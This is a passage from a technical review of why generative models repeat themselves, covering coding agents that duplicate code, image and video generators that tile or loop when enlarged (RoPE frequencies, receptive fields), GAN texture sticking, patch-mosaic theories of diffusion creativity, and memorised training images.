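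On average, 44% of the agents' lines were duplicated or needlessly wordy, compared with 19% in 473 human-written Python projects. The agents' share also grew about seven times as fast per stage as the human share did per sampled revision. The growth comparison is less reliable, since a revision may change only a few lines while each stage adds a whole feature. Telling GPT 5.5 to avoid wordy and over-engineered code lowered its share from 32% to 21%. Such prompts usually made the agents' initial code cleaner but didn't slow the growth much.

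*More Code, Less Reuse* (Huang, Jaisri and colleagues, 2026) compared code changes that agents and people had proposed to one real project. For each proposal, the study compared every new function with the existing ones, using vectors that represent what the code does, and recorded the highest similarity. The average was 0.29 for agents and 0.15 for people, but most of the difference came from scores between 0.3 and 0.8, which may indicate related functions rather than true duplicates.

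The agents in these tests fit the older finding that models duplicate more code than people do. The figures for runaway repetition and bug copying come from older models and much simpler set-ups, so applying them to current agents would require new measurements.

### Does a duplicated block mean a missing abstraction?

In one of Orlanski and colleagues' tests, Opus 4.7 duplicated code even though it clearly had access to a suitable abstraction. Its program's main function grew from 38 to 240 lines over eight stages. Seven command-line options each had their own pair of nearly identical branches, one for the form `--X val` and one for `--X=val`, and no shared function handled them. In the first stage, the agent had used argparse, Python's standard tool for reading such options, but it later replaced this with the duplicated branches.

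In *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how often coding agents duplicate existing code instead of reusing it. Agents based on four recent models received five successive requests in an existing Python project. For each request, a reference solution showed which earlier functions the agent could usefully call. The agents opened at least 98.9% of the relevant functions they had written themselves, but called only 67% to 86% of them. By the fifth request, agents had duplicated the logic of at least one function in about half of the projects.

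If we count a function that the agent wrote and reopened as an abstraction it has, then the agent fails to use an abstraction it has 14% to 33% of the time. Even if an agent without the abstraction always failed, a single failure would favour the explanation that the agent lacks it by only about 3 to 1 at the 33% rate and 7 to 1 at the 14% rate. Some of these failures are not mistakes, because a good solution need not call the same functions as the reference solution.

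In a further experiment with Qwen3.7-plus, Ma and colleagues changed only the part of the request about earlier work. The agent called 30% of its relevant earlier functions when given no information about them, 68% when given a list of their names, inputs and behaviour, and 29% when given their complete source code. The share of tests passed stayed between 70% and 72%. The network was the same each time, so most of the additional reuse must have drawn on an ability it already had. However, the list came with encouragement to reuse the functions and the source code did not, so it is unclear whether the format or the encouragement caused the difference.

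Calling an existing function is easier than noticing that several blocks need one. Refactoring, which means improving the structure of code without changing what it does, tests that noticing more directly. *CodeTaste* (Thillen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 100 large refactorings that human developers had made, giving them either detailed instructions or just a few words about the area to improve. The score multiplies whether the code still passes its tests by how fully the change follows the human one. GPT-5.2 scored 69.6% with detailed instructions and 7.9% with the short description. Writing a plan first raised the lower score to 15.1%.

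This suggests that agents can carry out a restructuring much more reliably than they can propose it. But the low score measures agreement with one developer's choice, and other improvements may be just as good. Thillen and colleagues did not test how often a second developer would choose the same change. Many of the refactorings also had purposes other than removing duplicates.

A more specific experiment would start from blocks that the model has duplicated. In a fresh session, the researcher would ask it to change a behaviour that all the copies share, without mentioning that there are several. If the model updates every copy or merges them into one function, it has recognized what they have in common. If it changes only one, the researcher could point out the others and ask for a shared function. Writing that function correctly would mean that the model could form the abstraction but had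 not noticed the need for it. Only failure at both steps, on code short enough for the model to handle, would be good evidence that the model lacks the abstraction.

None of these duplication studies examined what the model represents internally, but probes could test this. In Dinh and colleagues' bank problem, a researcher could train a probe to predict the variable's value from the network's activity after each line, then apply it to the version with the reversed operator. If the probe gave the correct negative value while the model still wrote the usual check, the network would represent the program's state without using it to choose the next line. The probe would also have to do better than one trained on the raw text.

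## Why do images and videos repeat when they are larger or longer than in training?

Image and video generators train on a limited range of sizes, but users often want a larger picture or a longer clip. To produce one, the program can run the same weights on a larger grid of points. The tiling in Stable Diffusion already appears at 512 by 1024 pixels, twice the training size, and gets worse at 1024 by 1024. The video model CogVideoX-5B trained on 49-frame clips. When it generates twice as many frames, it often restarts the action instead of continuing it.

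Images and videos that are larger or longer than those in training repeat mostly because of how the network distinguishes one position or moment from another, whereas many loops in text are sustained by induction heads.

### How much of the picture a filter covers

The receptive field of a point in a network is the part of the input that can affect that point. A single convolution filter covers only a few neighboring points, but stacking layers makes the field larger. The field's size in pixels stays the same when the picture grows, so doubling the picture's width and height reduces the share of the picture it covers to a quarter of what it was.

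Suppose each point's receptive field is 512 pixels wide. In a picture 1024 pixels wide, the fields of a point near the left edge and a point near the right edge don't overlap. The convolutions on each side could then build a complete object without any information about the other side.

Stable Diffusion also has attention layers, which cover the whole picture. Earlier researchers had blamed them for the poor results, because a picture of 1024 by 1024 has four times as many tokens as one of 512 by 512. He et al. tested the two explanations separately. To test the attention explanation, they divided the enlarged grid into slices of regularly spaced points, each with as many tokens as in training, and ran attention within each slice. The pictures looked almost the same as before.

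The change that corrected the number of objects was the wider convolution filters. To widen them, the researchers inserted gaps between the elements of each filter, a technique they call re-dilation. A filter with r elements per side and a spacing of d covers a width of

r′ = d(r − 1) + 1

so a filter three elements wide covers five points when d = 2. They reduced the noise and repeated edges this caused by using wider spacing in the deep layers and early denoising steps than elsewhere.

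They measured the overall result with FID, a distance between the statistics of generated and real pictures (lower is better). For Stable Diffusion 2.1 at 1024 by 1024, re-dilation lowered FID from 29.9 to 20.9, while rescaling attention, as the earlier researchers had proposed, lowered it only to 29.0. FID does not measure the number of objects in a picture, so comparing the pictures directly gives better evidence about tiling.

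The prompt can also cause repeated objects. To save memory, programs such as DemoFusion build a large picture from overlapping patches of the training size, guided by a small version of the picture. Every patch receives the whole prompt, so if the user asks for an astronaut, even a patch of empty sky is generated from a prompt for an astronaut. *AccDiffusion* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2024) traced the small extra objects in these pictures to this use of the prompt. Without the prompt, the extra objects disappeared, but the details got worse. Without the guidance from the small version, large objects repeated instead.

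In this case the network draws the extra astronauts because the program includes the astronaut in every patch's prompt. To prevent this, Lin and colleagues give each patch only the words that apply to it, which they work out from the attention maps of the small picture.

### Why rotary positions repeat

Many newer generators are diffusion transformers, which use attention over all the tokens, so a narrow receptive field can't explain their tiling. The likely cause is rotary position embedding (RoPE).

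RoPE splits each query and key into pairs of numbers and treats each pair as a point on a plane. At position p, it rotates the pair by the angle pθ, with a different frequency θ for each pair. Each pair then contributes a term to the attention score between two tokens:

|q| |k| cos(θΔ + φ)

Here Δ is the distance between the tokens, |q| and |k| are the lengths of the two vectors, and φ depends on the angle between them before rotation. The cosine returns to the same value whenever θΔ grows by a full turn, so the pair has a period of

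N = 2π/θ

Pictures use separate sets of frequencies for height and width, and videos add a third for time.

Suppose a model trains on clips of 50 frames and one of its pairs has a period of 50, so θ = 2π/50 ≈ 0.126. Within a training clip, this pair gives every frame a different angle. In a clip of 100 frames, frame 60 has the same angle as frame 10, frame 61 the same as frame 11, and so on. To keep all 100 angles different, θ has to fall to 2π/100 ≈ 0.063. For a model with training length L and a clip s times as long, the condition for avoiding repetition is

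θ ≤ 2π/(Ls)

The other pairs still distinguish frame 60 from frame 10. A pair with a period of 500, for example, turns by 36 degrees over those 50 frames. The action should therefore restart only if the network depends heavily on the repeating pair, and researchers have to test whether it does.

### Lowering one frequency

*RIFLEx* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2025) identifies the pair whose period is closest to the frame where the repetition first appears, and calls its frequency the intrinsic frequency. In HunyuanVideo, an open video model, the first repeat came between frames 178 and 200, depending on the video, and the closest period was always 200. This match is weak evidence by itself, because some period will always be closest.

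The stronger evidence comes from changing that frequency alone. The researchers doubled the length of the clips without further training and compared three settings: the original frequencies, only the intrinsic frequency lowered to meet the condition, and all frequencies halved. They counted a clip as free of repetition if its later part differed from its opening by more than a set amount.

| Model and measure | Original frequencies | One frequency lowered | All frequencies halved |
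|---|---|---|---|
| HunyuanVideo, clips free of repetition | 36% | 72% | 86% |
| HunyuanVideo, motion score | 63 | 57 | 11 |
| CogVideoX-5B, clips free of repetition | 47% | 54% | 59% |
| CogVideoX-5B, motion score | 59 | 59 | 5 |

Halving every frequency prevents repetition but almost stops the motion, because neighboring frames then have nearly the same angles. Lowering only one frequency keeps the motion. The improvement is clear for HunyuanVideo but small for CogVideoX-5B until that model is fine-tuned on 20,000 videos of the original length. After fine-tuning with the lowered frequency, 61% of its clips were free of repetition, compared with 13% after the same kind of fine-tuning with the original frequencies.

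An older method, borrowed from language models, lowers slow frequencies more than fast ones, without regard to which one causes the repetition. On HunyuanVideo, it left 81% of clips free of repetition at twice the training length, but only 20% at 2.3 times. Zhao and colleagues explain that the method happens to lower the intrinsic frequency far enough for twice the length but not for 2.3 times. With their own method, 54% of clips were free of repetition at 2.3 times the training length.

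Lowering the faster frequencies instead made the videos slower, and lowering the slowest ones had almost no effect. *ReRoPE* (2026) calculates that the slowest pair in a typical video model turns by only about one degree over 100 frames, so the network can hardly use it to tell frames apart, whether or not its frequency is lowered.

This remedy needs fine-tuning to work well at three times the training length, and at four times the quality drops sharply. The researchers suggest that a signal whose frequency is lowered this far changes too little from frame to frame to be useful.

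### Videos that freeze instead of looping

Wan, another open video model, also uses RoPE but does not loop when its clips are too long. In a later paper, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *UltraViCo*, explained the difference by averaging the attention scores between frames at each distance Δ. The average is a sum of waves, one for each frequency:

S(Δ) = C + Σᵢ aᵢ cos(θᵢΔ + bᵢ)

C, aᵢ and bᵢ are constants that depend on the model, and bᵢ is usually close to zero.

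Waves with periods of 50, 25 and 12.5 frames all peak together every 50 frames because their frequencies are whole-number multiples of the lowest, while waves with periods of 50, 31 and 19 frames rarely come close to peaking together. HunyuanVideo's frequencies are like the first set, and its strongest wave and the ones that line up with it make up 79.6% of the total amplitude, compared with at most 31.6% in Wan.

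When one rhythm dominates like this, the repetition follows in a few steps:

1. A token gives nearly equal attention to two frames that are one period T apart.
2. RoPE depends only on distances, so shifting both tokens by T leaves the attention between them nearly unchanged.
3. Together, these two facts mean that the tokens at frames i and i + T attend to the whole clip in nearly the same way.
4. They therefore receive nearly the same weighted average of the same values, and the network produces nearly the same content at both frames.

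Blocking attention between frames separated by multiples of T largely removed the repetition, which is good causal evidence for the explanation.

At three times its training length, Wan's videos became blurred and barely moved, and its motion score fell from 51 to 6. Its lower rate of looping therefore doesn't show that it represents how events unfold better than the other models do.

Zhao and colleagues attribute both failures to attention spreading over too many frames, and looping in particular to attention spreading in a regular pattern. They multiplied the positive attention scores for distant frames by 0.9, and used a smaller factor near multiples of T in HunyuanVideo. Wan's motion score recovered to 46. In HunyuanVideo, a score that is higher when videos repeat less rose from 53 to 100 at three times the training length, and from 31 to nearly 100 at four times.

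Periodic attention does not always lead to looping. *Parameterized Stripe Attention for Efficient Video Generation* (2026) describes regular diagonal stripes in the attention maps of both HunyuanVideo and Wan 2.1, and attributes them partly to RoPE. Wan does not loop despite these stripes. Looping seems to depend more on how strongly one period dominates.

### Tiled pictures from transformers

In *UltraImage*, Zhao and colleagues applied the same reasoning to the image generators Flux and Qwen-Image. They changed the frequencies for picture height one at a time. Lowering a high frequency blurred fine textures, and lowering a low one had almost no effect. Only a middle frequency, with a period close to the training height, controlled the tiling.

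They call this the dominant frequency and define it by the training height. That makes it a better prediction than the intrinsic frequency in video, which the researchers identified from the repetition it was meant to explain. When they varied the picture's height, content repeated when the height exceeded the dominant period but not otherwise.

The period is close to the training height, so this test can't easily separate the effects of exceeding each. Changing the frequency can separate them because the picture stays the same size. For Flux at 3600 by 3600 pixels, correcting the dominant frequencies lowered FID from 206 to 108 and removed most of the repetition.

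In Qwen-Image, some weaker repetition remained after the first correction. The researchers suspect that training on pictures of several sizes gave the model more than one dominant frequency. Their procedure therefore measures any remaining repetition, corrects the frequency that best matches it, and continues until none is left.

Large pictures are also blurry, because attention spreads over more tokens. Sharpening the attention restored detail and, combined with the frequency correction, lowered Flux's FID to 83. But too much sharpening caused new repetition. Perhaps very sharp attention covers so little of the picture that distant regions develop separately, much as they seem to in a convolutional network with a narrow receptive field.

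Later methods adjust position more flexibly. Issachar, Yariv and colleagues (2025), in *DyPE*, start from the fact that a diffusion model settles the broad layout of a picture early and the fine detail later. One version of their method replaces position m with

m / s^κ(t)

where s is the enlargement factor and κ(t) falls from 1 at the first denoising step to 0 at the last. For a picture four times as wide as in training, the method first divides positions by 4, halfway down the schedule (κ = 0.5) by 2, and at the end by 1. The last steps thus use the original encoding, which preserves fine detail. Combined with another way of stretching positions, the approach improved Flux pictures of 4096 by 4096 pixels. If the layout has already settled by then, restoring the original encoding should not bring the extra objects back.

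Rajabi, Shaban and colleagues (2026), in *SEGA*, also adapt to the picture itself. At each step, their program measures how much of the unfinished picture consists of broad shapes and how much of fine detail. It then scales each RoPE frequency by

m × (1 − σs)

where m depends on the enlargement, s is positive for frequencies that match strong patterns in the picture and negative for weak ones, and σ grows from near 0 to near 1 as structure emerges from the noise. Weak patterns therefore get more help. A foggy lake and a crowded market need different settings, which a fixed correction can't provide. On both Flux and Qwen-Image, this gave more coherent structure and finer detail than earlier methods that needed no extra training.

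### Long videos that jump back to the start

Some video models generate a few frames at a time and base each group on earlier frames. They can run for minutes, but errors build up. To stabilize the video, LongLive and Self-Forcing++ always keep the first few frames in memory as attention sinks, along with the most recent frames.

*LoL* (Cui, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that both models suddenly return to the opening scene. The jumps came at latent frames 132 and 201, whatever the prompt or starting noise. Latent frames are compressed units that a decoder turns into ordinary video. At the models' normal rate, the jumps come after about 33 and 50 seconds.

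A single period does not explain them. The closest one to 132 is 118, and changing that frequency did not stop the jumps. Neither did changing any other frequency alone. Cui and colleagues instead measured how well all K frequencies line up at a distance Δ:

C(Δ) = |(1/K) Σₖ exp(iθₖΔ)|

Each term is an arrow of length 1 turned by the angle θₖΔ. C is 1 when all the arrows point the same way and 0 when they point evenly in all directions. The jumps came almost exactly at local peaks of C.

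At those points, nearly all the attention heads in a layer also gave heavy weight to the opening frames simultaneously. In normal frames, they gave most weight to the frames being generated. The researchers therefore used slightly different frequencies for each head so that the heads' peaks no longer coincided. This greatly reduced the jumps without retraining, and the researchers then generated videos up to 12 hours long.

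LongLive and Self-Forcing++ both build on Wan 2.1, the model that froze in the earlier tests. Whether a video repeats evidently depends on both the position encoding and how the program generates the video. These models keep the opening frames in memory, so their videos can return to those frames.

The content of those frames may matter too. *DySink* (2026) points out that when a scene has changed a lot, its opening frames can pull the video back towards an outdated picture. Its method retrieves earlier frames that suit the current scene instead of always using the first ones. Better retrieval does not remove the positional problem, though, because even a well-chosen frame can trigger a jump if its position lines up badly.

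### Details that stick to the screen

Older image generators had a different problem with position. StyleGAN2 is a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator learns to make pictures that a second network, the discriminator, cannot distinguish from real ones. Small changes to the generator's input can turn a face or move an animal. Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2021) noticed in *Alias-Free Generative Adversarial Networks* that fur and hair often stayed at the same pixels while the head moved. They called this texture sticking.

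In an average of many slightly different pictures of the same animal, much of the fur stayed sharp. If the fur had moved with the animal, the average should have been blurred everywhere.

A convolutional generator applies the same filters everywhere, but it can still attach details to particular pixels. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2020) had already found one way this can happen, in *Positional Encoding as Spatial Inductive Bias in GANs*. At the border of a picture, a filter extends past the edge, and the program fills the missing points with zeros. If every point in the picture has the value 1, a 3 by 3 filter that adds up the nine points it covers gives 9 in the middle, 6 along an edge and 4 in a corner. Further layers carry these differences inwards, so the padding unintentionally gives the network information about position.

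Xu and colleagues tested this with SinGAN, which learns from a single picture and starts from random noise with the same statistics everywhere. With padding, it placed balloons, sky and ground sensibly, but without padding it scattered balloon textures with no overall arrangement. They also gave StyleGAN2 the same starting value at every point. With padding, the pictures still had similar structures along their borders, but without it, one color or pattern filled the whole picture. Too little information about position can therefore cause repetition as well.

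Padding was one of several sources of position information in StyleGAN2. Random noise added at each pixel also provided fixed reference points, as did aliasing, the faint traces of the pixel grid that remain when a network enlarges a picture or applies sharp nonlinear functions. Karras and colleagues designed StyleGAN3 to work on a slightly larger canvas and crop it, removed the noise, and filtered out the traces of the grid.

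They measured the effect by shifting the generator's input and checking whether the picture shifted with it:

score = 10 log₁₀(peak² / mean squared difference)

Here "peak" is the full range of pixel values. On 256-by-256-pixel pictures of faces, the score rose from 16 to 63 decibels, so the mean squared difference became nearly 50,000 times smaller.

Removing the noise early in the redesign did not raise the score, apparently because the network could still use other leaks. But putting the noise back into the finished generator lowered the score from 63 to 24.

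Texture sticking did reflect how the generator represents images internally. Some of StyleGAN3's internal maps form coordinate systems that allow details to follow an object's surface, which Karras and colleagues did not see in StyleGAN2. The two generators have similar FID scores on still images, so the difference was visible only in motion. Some sticking remains in StyleGAN3, where a face's teeth do not move correctly when the head turns. The researchers suspect the cause is the discriminator, which they did not redesign, because it may favor teeth at certain pixels.

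Stable Diffusion also encodes absolute position. Loos and Linhardt (2025), in *Latent Diffusion U-Net Representations Contain Positional Embeddings and Anomalies*, trained a linear probe to predict which part of a picture a piece of the network's internal activity came from. The probe was right more than 90% of the time on new pictures when it used activity from the lower-resolution blocks. Activity from different corners was also unusually similar, even when the corners showed different things. The researchers have not established where this information comes from, but padding is an obvious candidate.

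If padding does contribute, the result of He and colleagues' re-dilation test has a second possible explanation. Wider filters cover more of the picture, but they also carry information from the borders further inwards, and either effect might correct the number of objects. To separate the two effects, researchers could keep the wider filters but generate a margin around the picture and crop it off, as in StyleGAN3. If the extra objects returned, the borders would be an important part of the explanation.

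### Position and knowledge of the subject

Changing one frequency in HunyuanVideo or widening Stable Diffusion's filters reduces repetition without giving the network any new information about people, animals or scenes. Improvements after fine-tuning are weaker evidence that the model already had the necessary knowledge, because the extra training could have taught it something.

The network's knowledge of how many objects belong in a scene evidently does not carry over to every picture size, as a world model's should. A painter who knows that a portrait shows one person would not add three more on a larger canvas, but the network leaves the extra figures in even though its attention covers the whole picture. This failure of layout is much narrower than not knowing what a person looks like or how many people a portrait usually shows.

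Where a repeat occurs can also help identify its cause. LongLive and Self-Forcing++ jump back at the same two positions whatever the prompt, so those jumps can't reveal much about any particular subject. Researchers could compare familiar and unfamiliar subjects at the same length and settings. If clips of an unfamiliar activity restarted much earlier than clips of people walking, missing knowledge would be a more plausible explanation.

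## Do image models build new pictures from copied patches?

In Stable Diffusion's oversized pictures, distant regions seem to develop without enough information about each other, and extra objects appear. A similar isolation between regions may explain how diffusion models produce new pictures, even though a model that performed its training task perfectly would only reproduce its training images.

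### Why a perfect denoiser copies

A diffusion model trains by predicting the noise ε in the mixture y = √a·x + √(1−a)·ε. Anyone who knows y and the noise can work out the clean image x, so the task amounts to estimating that image. With squared error, the best estimate is the average of all the images that could have produced y, weighted by their probabilities. The only candidates are the training images x₁, x₂ and so on, so the ideal denoiser computes

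x̂ = Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ, with wᵢ = exp(−dᵢ/2(1−a)) / Σⱼ exp(−dⱼ/2(1−a))

Here dᵢ is the sum of the squared pixel differences between y and √a·xᵢ.

Suppose there are only two training images, with d = 10 for one and d = 12 for the other. When the noise level 1−a is 0.5, the closer image has 88% of the weight. At a noise level of 0.1, the same values of d give it more than 99.99%. Each denoising step moves y towards the weighted average, and so towards the image with more weight, which then gains more. By the end, one training image has all the weight and the program has reproduced it.

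Real diffusion models sometimes reproduce a training image, but most of their pictures are new. The networks must therefore deviate from the ideal denoiser, and the puzzle is why their errors produce sensible pictures instead of nonsense.

### From whole images to patches

Kamb and Ganguli (2025), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, a paper they first released in December 2024, proposed that two limits of convolutional networks are enough to explain this. Locality means that the output at each pixel depends only on a patch of the input around it. Equivariance means that the network applies the same rule everywhere, so shifting the input shifts the output by the same amount. They then worked out the best denoiser that obeys these limits:

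1. With locality alone, the best estimate for the pixel at position p is still a weighted average over the training images, x̂(p) = Σᵢ wᵢ(p)·xᵢ(p). But the weights now compare only the patch around p with the patch at the same position in each training image. They differ from pixel to pixel, so one corner of the picture can converge on one training image while the opposite corner converges on another. This is the local score machine.
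2. With equivariance alone, the denoiser compares the whole picture with every shifted copy of every training image. It can only produce shifted training images.
3. With both limits, a pixel has no information about its own position. The denoiser has to compare its patch with the patches at all positions in all training images, so a patch from the top left of a photograph can end up anywhere. This is the equivariant local score machine.
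4. Because zero padding gives most networks some information about position near the border, a modified machine compares edge patches only with matching edge patches, and corner patches only with corner patches.

These machines need no training because they calculate each picture directly from the training images. Kamb and Ganguli proved that if the process settles, every pixel in the finished picture has the value of the central pixel of some training patch. This is the patch that most closely resembles the finished pixel's surroundings. They call such a picture a patch mosaic.

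Their simplest example has two training images, one all black and one all white. We can shrink it to a picture of four pixels in a ring, where each pixel's patch consists of itself and its two neighbors. The patches overlap, so the pixels' colors cannot be chosen independently. A black pixel between two white ones is in a patch that looks more like the white image, so it cannot stay black. Every pixel has to match at least one neighbor, which leaves six mosaics out of 2⁴ = 16 combinations: all black, all white, and four with two adjacent black pixels and two adjacent white ones. The ideal denoiser could produce only the two uniform pictures. The number of mosaics grows quickly with size, and a ring of 20 pixels allows 15,126.

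### Predicting individual pictures

Kamb and Ganguli tested the theory on two kinds of small convolutional network, a ResNet with eight layers and a UNet, which also processes shrunken versions of the picture. The training pictures were at most 32 pixels wide and showed handwritten digits (MNIST), clothes (FashionMNIST), animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10) or faces (CelebA). The researchers gave each network and its matching machine the same starting noise and compared the two finished pictures pixel by pixel. The table shows the median r² over 100 starting noises, where 1 is a perfect match.

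| Network and data | Patch theory | Ideal denoiser |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet, MNIST | 0.94 | 0.61 |
| ResNet, FashionMNIST | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.95 | 0.42 |
| ResNet, CelebA | 0.96 | 0.47 |
| UNet with attention, CIFAR-10 | 0.77 | 0.48 |

UNets without attention scored between 0.89 and 0.93. The ideal denoiser produces nothing new, so its scores give a rough baseline for agreement. It still reaches 0.68 on FashionMNIST, probably because most of those pictures show one garment centered on a plain background.

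The theory has one adjustable setting, the patch size. The researchers fitted it to each convolutional network by trying several sizes at every denoising step and choosing the one that brought the theory's noise predictions closest to the network's. The best size shrank from a large part of the picture at the start to 3 by 3 pixels at the end. Fitting makes a match easier to get, but one number per step can't specify what a particular picture should show, so the match is still strong evidence for the theory.

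### Pants with three legs

The networks trained on FashionMNIST sometimes drew pants with three legs, shirts with three arms or shoes with two toes. Given the same noise, the patch theory produced the same mistakes, and it also explains why they happen. During the last 30% of the generation process, the patches are less than about five pixels wide. Two regions farther apart than that can both develop into a leg, because neither has any information about how many legs the picture already contains.

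A third leg is good evidence that nothing in these networks enforces the number of legs during the late steps. It does not show that they learned the wrong number, since all the training pictures had the right one.

Counting errors may be especially hard to fix with a caption. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Breakdown of Local Denoising as Semantic Speciation*, distinguish two effects a label can have. The label "cat" explains why a cat's head in one place goes with a cat's tail in another, so once the label is known, distant regions depend less on each other. Knowing a count instead makes them depend more on each other. If a shirt has exactly two sleeves and both are already on the left, there can be none on the right.

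The researchers expect labels to work mostly like "cat" in natural pictures. In Stable Diffusion 3, they measured how much the network's predictions changed when its image tokens could attend only to nearby image tokens. A five-word description of the scene reduced that change by 21%, and a description of 35 to 39 words reduced it by 24%. A description evidently replaces some, but far from all, of the information that would otherwise come from distant parts of the picture.

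### What attention adds

Attention lets every part of a picture draw on every other part, which breaks the theory's main assumption. The theory still predicted the pictures made by the UNet with attention much better than the ideal denoiser did, even though Kamb and Ganguli reused the patch sizes they had fitted to the ResNet. Some of the network's pictures were as incoherent as the mosaics, and some were coherent but looked nothing like the mosaics. In the largest group, the network produced a recognizable object that seemed to be cut out of the mosaic, often with a smoother background.

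Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Concurrence of Symmetry Breaking and Nonlocality Phase Transitions in Diffusion Models*, restricted attention in a trained DiT-XL, a diffusion transformer that generates 256-by-256-pixel images from a chosen category. When they limited the attention of each token in the 16-by-16 image grid to a window seven tokens wide, a request for a golden retriever produced several small dogs that merged into one another.

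Full attention mattered most in the middle of the process. Restoring it only then kept the dog more coherent than restoring it only at the beginning and end. In Stable Diffusion 3, the critical period came very close to the start, when the picture is almost pure noise. For MNIST digits, *Local Diffusion Models and Phases of Data Distributions* similarly predicts a narrow period in which any local denoiser must fail.

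These interventions are good evidence that attention coordinates distant regions. However, DiT-XL was trained with full attention, so some of the damage may come from restricting it to a window it wasn't trained with. The window also doesn't isolate regions completely, because information can travel from one window to the next through successive layers.

### Where locality comes from

Kamb and Ganguli attribute locality to convolution, but Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025) attribute it to the pictures in *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics*. Nearby pixels in a photograph tend to have similar values, so they are the most useful for removing noise from one another. The best linear denoiser, which only multiplies pixel values by fixed weights, relies on nearby pixels in much the same way as a deep network. The pattern of useful pixels changed drastically on specialized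 collections of pictures. The paper's own denoiser, calculated from the correlations between pixels, also matched a trained network more closely than earlier denoisers with hand-designed patches did.

Transformers offer a useful test of whether local behavior depends on convolution, because their attention layers have no built-in preference for nearby pixels. Hunt, Kamb and Ganguli (2026), in *An exact information theory of generalization phase transitions in Bayesian diffusion models*, trained diffusion transformers, and UNets with attention layers, on 10,000 pictures from each of four collections. After 30 passes through the data, the local machines predicted the networks' pictures with a median r² of roughly 0.85 to 0.93. This time the researchers chose the patch sizes that best removed noise from held-out pictures, without fitting them to the networks. Local behavior evidently doesn't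 require convolution, which favors Lukoianov and colleagues' account.

But architecture also matters. In the original experiments on faces, each output of the ResNet could depend on an area at most 17 pixels wide, while the UNet could use the whole picture. The UNet produced better-structured faces. The local score machine, which uses every pixel's position, predicted these best, while the equivariant machine was the better predictor of the ResNet's looser faces. Both networks were trained on the same faces, so the data can't explain this difference.

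Hunt and colleagues add a further reason for small patches, which is that a large one would identify a single training image. In their theory, the uncertainty about which of N training images a noisy patch came from is

uncertainty = ln N − I

where I is the information the patch carries about the image. With 10,000 images, ln N is about 9.2. If a patch carries 7 units of information, the uncertainty is 2.2, as if about nine images were equally likely. If I reaches 9.2, only one candidate remains and the denoiser copies it. The best patch size is usually close to this limit. For the collections they examined, the size suggested by pixel correlations is very similar, so the two explanations are hard to separate.

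### From small pictures to text-to-image models

The close match between theory and network was measured on pictures at most 64 pixels wide and, for networks with attention, early in training. With more training, the transformers' pictures changed from mosaics into coherent objects. On CIFAR-10, the median r² fell only from 0.91 to 0.88 between 30 and 400 passes through the training data, but Hunt and colleagues found the visible change larger than this drop would imply. The theory can therefore reach a high r² without accounting for much of what makes a picture coherent.

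Size alone may not be the obstacle. Hunt and colleagues calculate that a local denoiser needs only slowly growing amounts of data as natural pictures get wider:

ln N ∝ Lᵋ

L is the width of the picture, and ε is typically between 0.1 and 0.3. If ε is 0.1 and 10,000 pictures are enough at a width of 32 pixels, about 450,000 would be enough at 1,024 pixels. A model needs this much data to avoid copying while using the relevant pixel correlations, but having it doesn't guarantee that the model will draw the right number of legs.

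Text-to-image models also take captions as input, and many of them remove noise from a compressed version of the picture instead of from its pixels. None of these studies used training patches to predict the individual pictures such a model makes. The results for Stable Diffusion 3 suggest that a local theory might describe how the model fills in detail after the early steps set the layout, but not how it sets the layout.

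The theory may need more than different patches to explain other kinds of generator. *A Boltzmann Kernel for Discrete Diffusion* (2026) extends it to models that work on tokens. For masked diffusion, which hides tokens instead of adding noise, locality and equivariance do not fully explain how denoising produces new outputs.

### What the networks store

Some programs do build pictures from patches. *Efficient and Training-Free Single-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) describes one that generates variations of a single picture by comparing noisy patches with patches from the original. It has no trained network, so the original picture is its only source of visual detail. Patching can leave obvious traces. In *Fast and Scalable Analytical Diffusion* (2026), one formula-based denoiser produced collages in which human hands from the training pictures appeared where they didn't belong.

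A small convolutional network can't store its training patches in full. The six main layers of Kamb and Ganguli's ResNet contain about 3.5 million weights, which take up 14 megabytes at the usual 32 bits each, while the 50,000 training pictures in CIFAR-10 take up 154 megabytes. The network could still store a selection of the patches or a compressed version of them.

A stronger objection to literal copying comes from networks with no training pictures in common. Hunt and colleagues trained two networks on separate halves of their data and gave both the same starting noise. Early in training, the two networks drew nearly identical pictures. Local machines built from the separate halves also agreed with each other, so the networks' agreement is compatible with the theory. But it means the picture doesn't depend on any particular stored patch, because a large enough collection of other photographs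 contains patches that work just as well.

The sharp edges of the patches also seem to be more a feature of the theory than of the networks. In *Filtered Posterior Mean Collections* (2026), Niedoba, Zwartsenberg and Wood replaced them with weights that could fall off gradually with distance, and tuned the weights to a trained network. This reduced the error of three existing patch theories on CIFAR-10, including on test pictures. The result shows that a hard-edged patch isn't the best description of what the network uses, though some improvement is unsurprising because they fitted many more numbers.

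A network can also generate detailed textures from a short list of features. Zhao and Simoncelli (2026), in *Learning a Maximum Entropy Model for Visual Textures using Diffusion*, trained a model that represents any texture, such as bark or grass, with 512 numbers. When they gave it numbers halfway between those for two textures, it produced a uniform texture with intermediate features. A program that stored patches might instead place pieces of both side by side, as an older texture model generally did. The result shows that realistic local detail is possible without a library of patches, though not that ordinary image generators use such features.

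Kamb and Ganguli derived their machines from the two limits and did not search the networks for stored patches. Their results show that comparing patches produces nearly the same pictures as a small convolutional network, but they don't show that the network itself stores patches. It more likely stores a compressed summary of which local patterns are common and what usually surrounds them.

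## What happens inside an image model when it reproduces a training picture?

Stable Diffusion sometimes reproduces a particular training photograph, which it couldn't do from a summary of common local patterns alone. In *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?*, Somepalli, Singla and colleagues (2022) used the model to generate pictures from 9,000 of its training captions, then compared them with 12 million training pictures using a copy-detection network. About 170 of the generated pictures, or 1.88%, had a similarity score above 0.5, and many of these visibly reused an object, a background or a whole image. The search covered less than 0.6% of the training data, so the true rate was probably higher.

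None of the generated pictures matched the training picture that its caption came from. Certain phrases seemed to trigger the copying instead. When a prompt included "Canvas Wall Art Print", the same sofa from the training data appeared about 20% of the time, whatever the wall art was supposed to show.

### Why duplicates are only part of the explanation

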